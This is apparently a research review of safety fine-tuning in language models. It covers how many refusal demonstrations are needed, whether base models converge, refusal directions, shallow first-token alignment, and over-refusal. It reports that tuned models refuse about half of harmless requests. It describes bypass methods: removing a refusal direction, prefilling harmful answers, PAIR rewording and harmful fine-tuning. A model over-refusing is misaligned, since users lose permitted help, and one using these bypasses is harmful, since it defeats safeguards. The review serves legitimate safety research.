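On the model with 7 billion weights, 1,000 STAR-1 examples gave a higher safe-reply rate (93.3%) than all 40,000 SafeChain examples (70.6%). Using only 1,000 SafeChain examples gave 67.1%. The two datasets differ in their requests, policies and filtering, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each. Another 1,000 examples from the same source as STAR-1, but with lower GPT-4o scores, gave 83.9%, and this gap of about 9 points can be attributed more directly to filtering.

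*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) similarly found that 700 selected safety examples from a dataset worked about as well as all 40,000. Training on the full set reduced reasoning models' harmful compliance from 19–38% to 1–2.5%. The selection method mattered here too, because when a language model judge chose the examples, it took 5,616 to reach a similar level.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the fewest examples. It trained a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, separately on 10 examples from each of three safety datasets. The model's average rate of safe replies rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, 98.2% and 88.4%, respectively. With about 1,000 examples from the same datasets, the rates were 99.5%, 98.4% and 98.4%. However, the models trained on 10 examples also refused between 48% and 70% of the safe XSTest questions,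 up from none before training.

Ten examples can't teach a model what is harmful across all the subjects in these tests. Xie, Huang and colleagues conclude that the training activates knowledge the model already has. But s1.1-7B is not a base model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the related chat model they list for comparison, gives safe replies 82.8% of the time. The 10 examples may therefore have restored refusals that reasoning training had suppressed. A base model would probably need more examples, as Llama 3 did in Pham and colleagues' comparison. Xie, Huang and colleagues also updated all of the model's weights, which gives each example more effect than it would have with a low-rank LoRA.

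The reasoning studies also show that safety tuning can lower capability scores. Training on about 1,000 examples of short, direct refusals reduced s1.1-7B's average accuracy on reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on STAR-1 reduced it to 40.7%, although Wang, Tu and colleagues had found that STAR-1 caused losses of at most about 3 points on their own models. Bianchi and colleagues mixed their safety data with 20,000 ordinary instructions, which probably helped preserve LLaMA's other abilities.

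### Larger doses, larger models and attacks

Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in their study. They did not test more than 2,000 safety demonstrations, examine whether larger models need more, or use adversarial prompts, which are requests disguised or reworded to get past a refusal.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned four chat models on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 of the earlier study's demonstrations, for ten passes. The largest set was slightly bigger than any in that study. On DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, every model had its lowest harmfulness score at 500 or 1,000 demonstrations. From the smallest set to the largest, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.9, 7.1, 6.3 and 6.4, and Qwen-2-7B scored 15.5, 6.8, 7.5 and 9.2. The small differences among the three larger sets could be chance, but there is no sign that thousands of similar demonstrations would help further.

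Kim and Kim used their 256 demonstrations on base models with 2, 3, 70 and 72 billion weights, and compliance on AdvBench was 1% or 2% for each model. So 256 demonstrations were enough for this easy test at every size. The minimum number needed could still rise or fall with model size below 256, because Kim and Kim did not look for it.

A larger dataset may still help against attacks. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on STAR-1's 1,000 examples with one trained on 15,000 examples from another dataset, RealSafe-R1. Neither complied with any direct harmful request. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, the STAR-1 model complied 42% of the time and the RealSafe-R1 model 8%. But a third model, trained on only 1,000 examples with differently written chains of thought,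 complied 12% of the time, so the content of the examples may explain much of the difference, rather than their number.

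## The same small dataset applied to different base models

The most direct test of convergence is to train several base models on the same small safety dataset and compare how often each answers harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues did this with three models in 2023, and Kim and Kim did it with eight in 2026. In both experiments, the tuned models behaved similarly on plainly worded requests. But neither team measured the untuned models, so the evidence that the models ended up close together is much stronger than the evidence that they started far apart.

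### Three models with similar curves

Bianchi and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They used the same mixtures of Alpaca instructions and safety demonstrations for all three, with the same prompt template, learning rate and LoRA rank. Each model became less harmful as the number of demonstrations rose. The researchers describe the results as similar across models, but they plotted the scores for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B without tabulating them, so the comparison is based on the shapes of the curves. Falcon, like LLaMA, kept its general abilities, and its score on the BoolQ reading test stayed between 74.7% and 75.4% regardless of the number of demonstrations.

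Meta pretrained the two LLaMA models on the same kinds of data, so only Falcon allows a comparison between model families. The two families may also have started with similar levels of harmfulness. Bianchi and colleagues found Guanaco much safer than LLaMA or Falcon models trained on Alpaca alone, which suggests that both had plenty of room to improve. The similar drop in harmfulness is good evidence that the same data work on both families, but weaker evidence that the data can remove a large difference between models.

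### Eight models after the same training

Kim and Kim began with four base models from four companies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. After removing prompts unrelated to safety, they took 256 safety demonstrations from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and added 1,024 Alpaca examples.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then rewrote the safe replies into a common format, with one short refusal statement followed by a rationale of at least two sentences. This was a modest change, since 222 of a comparable sample of 256 original examples already had a refusal followed by an explanation. Each base model was trained for ten passes through the data in batches of 64, with the same learning rate throughout. Kim and Kim later repeated the experiment on two smaller and two larger models from the same families.

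The table gives the harmful compliance rates after training.

| Base model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1% | 2% |

The models differ by at most 1 percentage point on AdvBench, even though the largest has about 28 times as many weights as the smallest. On MaliciousInstruct, they differ by at most 3 points among the four original models and 5 among all eight.

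Most of these gaps are too small to interpret. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 requests, so the difference between Mistral's 0% and Gemma-2-9B's 3% is three replies. A measured rate of 3% on 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. The measured rates also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.1 scored the four original models, their compliance was between 0% and 2% on AdvBench and either 0% or 1% on MaliciousInstruct.

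The runs with larger safety datasets give a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. Llama and Qwen had the highest compliance on AdvBench with 256 demonstrations, but Mistral and Gemma had the highest with 512. Changes in ranking like this suggest that most of the remaining differences are due to chance. Gemma-2-9B may be an exception on MaliciousInstruct, where its compliance rate was between 3% and 6% and was the highest or tied for the highest at all four dataset sizes.

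The close agreement also seems to depend somewhat on the uniform wording of the refusals. Kim and Kim trained the four models again after replacing the usual refusal statement with 15 hand-written variants, ranging from formal to sympathetic, but kept the requests and rationales the same. Compliance on AdvBench was 2% for Llama, 4% for Qwen, 6% for Gemma and 10% for Mistral. The spread grew from 1 percentage point to 8, though all four models still refused at least 90% of the requests.

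### Why "a few hundred" is not a fixed dose

Both experiments needed only a few hundred demonstrations, but the rest of the training was very different. The table compares Bianchi and colleagues' 500-demonstration mixture with Kim and Kim's standard recipe. Some figures for Bianchi and colleagues are upper limits because they may have kept a version of the model from before the end of training.

| | Bianchi and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
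|---|---|---|
| Safety demonstrations | 500 | 256 |
| Ordinary examples | 20,000 | 1,024 |
| Safety share of the data | 2.4% | 20% |
| Passes over the data | up to 4 | 10 |
| Exposures to safety demonstrations | up to 2,000 | 2,560 |
| Exposures to ordinary examples | up to 80,000 | 10,240 |
| Weight updates | up to about 625 | 200 |
| Safety demonstrations per update | about 3 | about 13 |

Kim and Kim's models saw far fewer ordinary examples, which reward answering and so pull against refusal.

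The two recipes differ even more in how many parameters they trained. Because their LoRA settings differed, Bianchi and colleagues trained about 2 million parameters in LLaMA 7B, while Kim and Kim trained roughly 170 million in Llama-3.1-8B.

If a developer adds 256 safety demonstrations to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trains for a single pass, the safety training is therefore much weaker. The demonstrations make up 1.3% of the data, and the model sees each one once instead of ten times. Neither experiment gives reason to expect 1% or 2% compliance from this training.

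### The makers' own chat versions

The four companies' own chat versions differ much more. Their compliance on AdvBench ranged from 3% for Gemma to 69% for Mistral. When Kim and Kim tested them on MaliciousInstruct, Gemma and Llama each complied with 4% of requests, Qwen with 25% and Mistral with 78%. That is a spread of 74 points, compared with 3 points for the four base models after the shared recipe.

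Mistral is the most informative case because Mistral AI built its chat version from the same pretrained weights that Kim and Kim used. The company's chat version had a 69% compliance rate on AdvBench, compared with 1% for the same weights trained on 256 safety demonstrations. Compliance therefore differed by 68 points between the two recipes on this base model, but by only 1 point between base models trained with the same recipe. This strongly suggests that the chat version's high compliance comes from how Mistral AI tuned it rather than from the base model resisting safety tuning.

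Kim and Kim trained base models that had never been through the companies' tuning, so the gap between the chat versions' 66-point spread and the 1-point spread of Kim and Kim's models doesn't measure how much the small dataset reduced the spread. The companies also had other aims, and their undisclosed recipes may differ in many ways besides the number of safety demonstrations. A low compliance rate isn't necessarily better, since Kim and Kim's tuned models refused many more harmless requests than the chat versions did.

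The comparison also provides little evidence about weaker training. Kim and Kim's training was strong enough to bring every model they tried to about the same rate on AdvBench. The base model might matter much more with 20 demonstrations, or with one pass over the data instead of ten.

### The missing starting rates

Showing that different base models converge requires measuring their rates on the same test before and after training. Kim and Kim report neither the untuned models' rates nor the rates after training on Alpaca alone. Bianchi and colleagues tested models trained on Alpaca alone, but not the untuned models.

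The claim that widely varying base models end up with similar refusal rates therefore combines results from separate studies. For example, in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 47.5% of 200 direct requests before tuning. After Kim and Kim's training, it refused 98% of AdvBench requests. The requests, prompts and scoring all differed, so the 50-point rise is only a rough guide to the effect of the safety data.

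Running the untuned models through Kim and Kim's tests would not have solved the problem, because their judge for harmful requests counts irrelevant text as refusal. A model that rarely gives a usable reply could therefore score as almost perfectly safe. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) gave 805 ordinary instructions to three of the same base models and to Gemma-2-2B, using a chat format the models had not learned. Human raters accepted between 1% and 6% of the replies.

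A more useful control is the same base model tuned on the same ordinary examples without safety data. An and colleagues provide a close match, with nearly the same training settings and an earlier version of the same judge. They added 100, 200 or 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' refusals to 1,000 ordinary examples and compared the results with those from training without refusals.

Adding refusals to the training data substantially raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate on a group of tests that included AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. The comparison used an unusual method that trains the model on replies without the requests that prompted them. It is still good evidence that ordinary examples are not enough to produce the high refusal rates in at least one of Kim and Kim's four models.

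The results of the two main experiments are also hard to combine because Bianchi and colleagues mainly scored how harmful a reply was, while Kim and Kim counted how many requests a model complied with. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared the two kinds of measure on models tuned on Alpaca. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can answer a request safely without refusing it. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth pass through the training data while compliance rose. A drop in Bianchi and colleagues' harmfulness score therefore can't be converted into a rise in refusal rate.

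### Before and after on the same test

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, come closer to the missing experiment, although most of their models were already instruction-tuned. They tested five models on 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts before and after training the models on mixtures of ordinary Arabic examples and refusals. The table shows refusal rates for two of the mixtures.

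| Model | Before | 20% refusals | 5% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2% | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 74.7% | 86.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Spread, all five | 16.3 points | 9.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Spread without Fanar | 16.3 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

A data mixture that is enough for most models can be too weak for another. Four of the models converged almost completely, but Fanar did not, and it was also the most sensitive to the mixture. Reducing the refusals from 20% to 5% of the data worsened its results by nearly 8 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for the others.

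The result for the 5% mixture is more reliable than the result for the 20% mixture. Zbib and colleagues trained each model four more times on each mixture to test whether the order of the examples mattered. In every set of runs with 5% refusals, the four models other than Fanar stayed within 2 points of one another. With 20% refusals, ALLaM's rate in these extra runs was 84% to 89%, below the 94.7% in the table.

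They also chose a best configuration for each of the five models, taking the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts among those that refused at least 90% of harmful ones. The chosen configurations all refused between 90.0% and 92.8% of harmful prompts. This agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because the selection rule made rates just above 90% likely.

These datasets were probably larger than Kim and Kim's. Zbib and colleagues trained three models on a mixture with 30% refusals, each for 313 steps of 32 examples, or about 10,000 examples. If the other mixtures were the same size, the one with 5% refusals contained about 500 refusals. They also updated all of the models' weights and made only one pass over the data.

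### How a floor effect can look like convergence

Because of the floor effect, a spread can shrink even if one model is still much closer to complying than another.

Log-odds make this easier to see. If a model refuses a share p of requests, its odds of refusing are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are

logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose, for illustration, that model A refuses 5% of requests (log-odds of about −2.94) and model B refuses 50% (log-odds of 0). Suppose also that safety tuning adds 6 to each model's log-odds and that a harder test then subtracts 4 from both.

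| Invented example | Model A refuses | Model B refuses | Spread | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5% | 50% | 45 points | 19 |
| After tuning | 95.5% | 99.8% | about 4 points | 19 |
| After tuning, harder test | 28% | 88% | 60 points | 19 |

Tuning seems to remove nine tenths of the spread, but B's odds of refusing are 19 times A's throughout. On the harder test, the spread is larger than it was at the start. Real models may not respond to training or harder tests in equal steps like these. The example only shows that the spread can shrink greatly without any convergence in the models' underlying tendency to refuse.

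Further training can also reveal differences that a refusal test misses. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that two versions of a model, matched after SFT, lost different amounts of refusal during preference optimization.

In the real results on AdvBench, Kim and Kim's tuned models complied with 1% or 2% of requests, so the highest odds of refusal were about twice the lowest. A leftover ratio of 19 would have been easy to see, because if one model refused 99% of requests, a model with odds 19 times lower would refuse only about 84%.

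However, a small initial difference in refusal could have persisted through safety tuning. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B refused 47.5% and 29.5% of direct requests, so their odds of refusing also differ by a factor of about 2. If Kim and Kim's base models started about that far apart, an equal effect from the safety data would be enough to explain their AdvBench results. Without the starting rates, we can't tell whether the models converged or kept their initial difference.

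Two experiments measured rates before and after training, and their results differ. In the STAR-1 study of reasoning models, training on 1,000 safety examples narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest safe-reply rates from about 33 percentage points to 6. The ratio between the highest and lowest odds of a safe reply fell much less, from about 3.9 to 2.6, so most of the apparent convergence came from all the rates approaching 100%.

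The Arabic results are more convincing. ALLaM's odds of refusing were 2.7 times those of Qwen2.5-7B before training and only about 1.1 times after training with 5% refusals. A scoring limit is unlikely to explain this, because the same judge scored some other versions of these models at nearly 98% refusal, well above the 92% in this comparison. The training therefore brought these two models' underlying tendencies to refuse closer together, although the initial difference was modest and both models could already refuse most of the harmful prompts.

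## Why a few hundred examples can be enough

The results with only 10 safety examples suggest that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to refuse, but it is unclear what the examples add. They may strengthen refusals that the base model already gives, teach it which style of reply to use, or change little beyond the first few words of its replies. The training loss may also produce larger updates in models with low refusal rates, which would help explain why different base models end up with similar refusal rates.

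### The refusal direction in base models

As a language model reads a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, and every layer updates that list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction:

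r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This gives one candidate for each layer and each token position between the request and the reply. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 32 instructions of each kind. They then changed the model's activations, x, while it was running:

- To add the direction, they replaced x with x + r in the layer that r came from.
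- To remove it, they replaced x with x − (x · r̂) r̂ in every layer, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This erases the part of the activation that lies along r.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing a single direction from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one Gemma model that was asked for the physical benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous.

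The same method works in some base models. Adding the direction to Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B made them refuse over 88% of JailbreakBench requests, whether the direction came from the base model or its chat version. This shows that the base models can produce refusals when the direction is added, but not that they would connect refusal with harmful requests on their own. Removing the direction is the more informative test, and it almost eliminated the refusals these two models already gave.

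LLaMA 1 7B is an exception. Adding the direction produced more refusals, though many of these were statements that the model did not understand or could not help. Removing the direction did not stop its refusals. Removing LLaMA's direction from Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA, did not stop refusals either, although removing Vicuna's own direction did.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether tuned models still depend on the base model's direction. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT-only version and with Meta's instruction-tuned version. The table shows refusal rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

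| Requests and change | Base | SFT only | Meta's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no change | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no change | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

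Removing the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on either tuned model, so their refusals did not depend on it. But adding it still made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests. SFT may therefore add a new refusal mechanism while leaving the old one usable.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found only a weak connection between the two directions in Olmo-3-7B. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.155. It would rarely exceed 0.07 by chance, so the base model had a faint precursor of the later direction. But the similarity did not grow over 13 late-pretraining checkpoints. The model's representation of moral content was much more stable, with a similarity of about 0.76 before and after tuning. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also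 found that tuning moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

Some base models have hardly any refusals to strengthen. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gave 60 AdvBench requests to successive versions of Olmo-2-1B. The base version refused few of them, and removing its refusal direction made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction made refusals less frequent.

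Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese*, found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the request and a separate one for refusal at the tokens just after it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

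These results suggest that models learn to recognize some harm and to write refusals during pretraining, but that the link between recognizing harm and refusing is stronger in some models than in others. Learning that link should take far less data than learning what is harmful, so a few hundred demonstrations could be enough even where the link starts out weak. However, most of the tuned models in these studies had far more training than 256 demonstrations. The studies can't show whether such a small dataset strengthens an existing link or creates a new one.

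### Tuning as a choice of style

Zhou and colleagues proposed a broader explanation in *LIMA* (2023), after tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, while tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. On this view, a base model can already write refusals, among many other kinds of reply, and the demonstrations teach it when to refuse.

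Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx challenged the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They found that scores on mathematics, coding and other tasks kept improving as they added tuning examples, which is hard to explain if tuning teaches only style. Refusal fits the hypothesis better, because a refusal takes little skill to write and the benefit of more demonstrations levels off after a few hundred. The new refusal directions in tuned models show that tuning changes more than surface wording, but a model could be using them to select a reply it could already write.

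If tuning only selects a style, a good prompt should be able to do the same without changing any weights. Kim and Kim tested this on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B. They put five example exchanges before each request. Two were ordinary questions with helpful answers. The other three gave safe replies to questions about revenge on a school bully, torturing a friend who had stolen money, and secretly influencing someone.

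On AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, three safety demonstrations in a prompt were almost as effective as 256 in training. With the three demonstrations in the prompt, the models complied with 0% to 7% of the requests, depending on the model and on how the safe replies were written. The range was 0% to 4% when the replies contained both a refusal statement and a rationale. After fine-tuning on 256 replies of that kind, the same three models complied with 0% to 3%.

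The demonstrations may not be the only cause of the refusals, though. The prompt also included instructions that replies must not contain harmful, unethical or illegal content and that the assistant could decline controversial topics. Such instructions could have a large effect on their own, as a much milder introduction did with Pythia. A fair test of the demonstrations would keep the instructions and remove the three safety examples. Even without that control, the experiment is strong evidence that these base models can refuse most plainly worded harmful requests without any change to their weights.

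### Changes in the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety tuning mainly changes how a reply begins. They first prefilled two base models' replies to 330 harmful instructions with refusal phrases, then had GPT-4 judge the completed replies. The table gives the share judged harmful.

| Start of the reply | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
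|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The two models' rates of harmful replies differed by 16.8 percentage points when they wrote their own openings, but by only 1.1 points after the longest refusal phrase. A shared opening can therefore make two base models behave alike without any training. Gemma gave more harmful replies than Llama when both wrote their own openings, but only about half as many as Llama after "I am unable", so a floor effect alone doesn't explain the change.

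To see where tuning had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model token by token. They used harmful answers written in advance and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position k:

Dₖ = Σ p_chat(v) · log( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ), summed over every possible next token v

Both probabilities depend on the request and on the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence is zero where the two models make identical predictions. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so a chat model that had already begun a harmful answer would continue it much as its base model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied enough of the harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

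A model needs little data to learn a change limited to the opening of its responses. Because base models usually complete a refusal once they have begun one, training can raise the refusal rate just by making such an opening more likely. If training makes it almost certain in every model, the models no longer differ in how often they begin to refuse.

Kim and Kim's tuned models fit this account. The researchers measured the entropy of the first token:

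H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible first token v

First-token entropy is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability, and an entropy of H is equivalent to e^H equally likely choices. After training on replies with a refusal statement and a rationale, the four models had entropies of 0.01 to 0.04 on AdvBench, or barely more than one choice. After training on rationales alone, they had entropies of 0.62 to 1.11, or about two to three choices. On ordinary instructions, entropy differed by at most 0.14 between the two kinds of training.

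But the models trained on rationales alone still complied with only 0% to 6% of harmful requests, so a high refusal rate does not require a near-certain stock opening, although such an opening does increase over-refusal. The first words may still matter in these models, since a reply that opens by calling the request "highly illegal and dangerous" is also unlikely to continue with instructions.

Labunets offers a reason why repeated openings could make a small dataset go further. For a demonstration whose first token is r, the gradient of that token's loss with respect to the model's final activation is

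g = Σ p(v) w(v) − w(r), summed over every possible first token v

where w(v) is the vector for token v in the output layer. Gradient descent moves the activation in the opposite direction, toward w(r). If every safety demonstration begins with the same token, they all share this part of the push, even when one request concerns malware and another concerns burglary. Hundreds of demonstrations can then work partly as repetitions of the same lesson.

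To test this, Labunets calculated the activation changes that one small training step on refusals would cause in the instruction-tuned Olmo-2-1B. In a middle layer, the average change pointed along the model's refusal direction, while training on other kinds of reply pushed activations the opposite way. The changes for 60 requests were concentrated in about one to three directions. The first-word account may therefore describe in the output the same change that the refusal direction describes inside the model.

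Labunets also trained this model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, using 40 examples and stopping once its refusal rate reached at least 60%. The model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so this result is weak evidence of how many examples a base model needs. But it shows that a small dataset can extend refusal to a harmless subject. When the 40 refusals began in more varied ways, the refusal behavior was harder to remove with a single direction. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that 15 different refusal statements produced less uniform compliance rates than one standard format.

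Safety tuning can also affect later parts of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, averaged over three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 by 2.7 times as much as standard DPO. A model may also continue to detect harm after it has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless replies became easier to distinguish using a model's internal states as the replies went on. The difference was clear mainly when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's reply. After shallow tuning, a model may therefore still be able to detect harm partway through an answer but not use that ability.

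### A stronger push on models that lag behind

None of this requires models with different starting refusal rates to converge fully. If tuning worked like adding an equally strong refusal direction to every model, it might raise each model's log-odds of refusing by roughly the same amount, as in the floor-effect example. The loss used in SFT suggests that tuning might instead have a stronger effect on models that start with lower refusal rates.

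Suppose that a model either refuses a particular request, with probability p, or answers it. Let z be the log-odds of refusing, so that p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A demonstration of a refusal gives a loss of −log p. Its derivative with respect to z is

d(−log p) / dz = −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

Gradient descent moves z against this slope, so the push toward refusal has size 1 − p. The push is 0.95 for a model that refuses with probability 5%, 0.5 for one at 50%, and 0.02 for one at 98%.

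If z moved exactly in proportion to the push, the two invented models in that example, which started at 5% and 50%, would nearly converge. Training that raised the first to 95.5% would raise the second to only 96.1%, and the ratio of their odds would fall from 19 to about 1.2. On a harder test that subtracted 4 from both log-odds, they would refuse 28% and 31% of requests. If training had instead shifted both log-odds by the same amount, they would refuse 28% and 88%. Harder tests can therefore help distinguish real catching up from a floor effect.

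Real training changes a model's weights rather than changing its log-odds directly. Labunets's analysis shows that the same gradient can move activations by different amounts, depending on how they respond to changes in the weights. Kim and Kim also used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the size of recent gradients. If one model's gradients are uniformly twice as large as another's, AdamW takes steps of about the same size in both. This weakens the argument when it is applied to separately trained models, though examples with larger gradients still contribute more to the update within a single batch.

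There is fairly good evidence within individual models that the effect of training seems to fade as the trained behavior becomes likely. Zhang and colleagues lowered compliance more by training on requests that a model had answered than on those it had already refused. Qi and colleagues did the opposite kind of training, using 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4%, 76.4% and 87.9% after two, four and six weight updates. The successive increases in log-odds are about 2.9, 2.4 and 0.8, which is a similar slowdown, although a rate across many requests is only a rough stand-in for the probability on one.

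Comparisons between models are less favorable. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models on the same mixture of 16,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 safety examples, and measured them before and after training on two harder tests. StrongREJECT combined direct requests with disguised ones, such as requests in code or role-play, and WildJailbreak consisted of adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies and the ratio between the highest and lowest odds of a harmful reply.

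| Test and training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Spread | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, base | 65.5% | 72.1% | 33.3% | 38.8 points | 5.2 |
| StrongREJECT, SFT | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% | 26.9 points | 6.5 |
| StrongREJECT, SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 3.6 points | 1.9 |
| WildJailbreak, base | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% | 7.9 points | 1.4 |
| WildJailbreak, SFT | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% | 12.5 points | 1.7 |
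| WildJailbreak, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% | 8.7 points | 1.4 |

Ordinary SFT did not help the weaker models catch up. On StrongREJECT, the spread fell but the odds ratio rose slightly. Qwen started with the fewest harmful replies and still improved the most in log-odds, by about 1.8, compared with 1.7 for Gemma and 1.3 for Llama. On WildJailbreak, both the spread and the odds ratio grew. These results are closer to a constant shift than to the 1 − p rule, although the shifts were not equal.

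Adding written reasoning to the safety examples brought the models closer together on StrongREJECT, where the odds ratio fell to 1.9, but not on WildJailbreak. Whether models catch up therefore depends on both the content of the training replies and the test.

The gradient argument can still hold for plainly worded requests. The 1 − p rule applies directly only to the training examples, and training on them may have little effect on how a model responds to a disguised request. On requests closer to the training data, one model does seem able to really catch up with another, as with ALLaM and Qwen2.5-7B in the Arabic experiment. Kim and Kim's similar rates on AdvBench could have arisen in the same way, but they alone are not evidence that the models' rates would stay similar on harder requests.

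## Refusal of harmless requests

The small datasets that make base models refuse harmful requests also make them refuse many harmless ones. After the same training, different base models refuse harmless requests at similar rates on some tests, but on others the rates differ widely even among models that refuse harmful requests about equally often.

Bianchi and colleagues found the problem in their original experiment when they gave the tuned LLaMA 7B models 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Some prompts used words with two meanings, as in shooting a photo, and others involved harmless targets, as in killing garden weeds. Exaggerated-safety replies became more common as the researchers added safety demonstrations. The model trained with 2,000 demonstrations, only 9% of its training data, gave such replies to more than half of the prompts. The researchers suspected that this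 happened because the training data contained too few examples like those in XSTest.

### Over-refusal after the same training

Kim and Kim measured over-refusal in the eight base models they had tuned on 256 safety demonstrations. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model answered, according to their strict judge.

| Base model | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 50% |
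| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 54% |

Every model failed to answer about half or more of the harmless requests, and the two largest did little better than the rest. The companies' own chat versions of the four mid-sized models answered 76% to 96% of the XSTest questions and 72% to 88% of the OKTest questions. Untuned base models such as Olmo-3-7B refuse few harmless requests, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the problem.

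The four mid-sized models differ by up to 12 percentage points on XSTest and 14 on OKTest, much more than on AdvBench, where the floor effect narrows the spread. In terms of odds, however, they differ about as much on harmless requests as on harmful ones. The highest odds of answering are about 1.6 times the lowest on XSTest, about 1.8 times on OKTest, and about 2 times on AdvBench.

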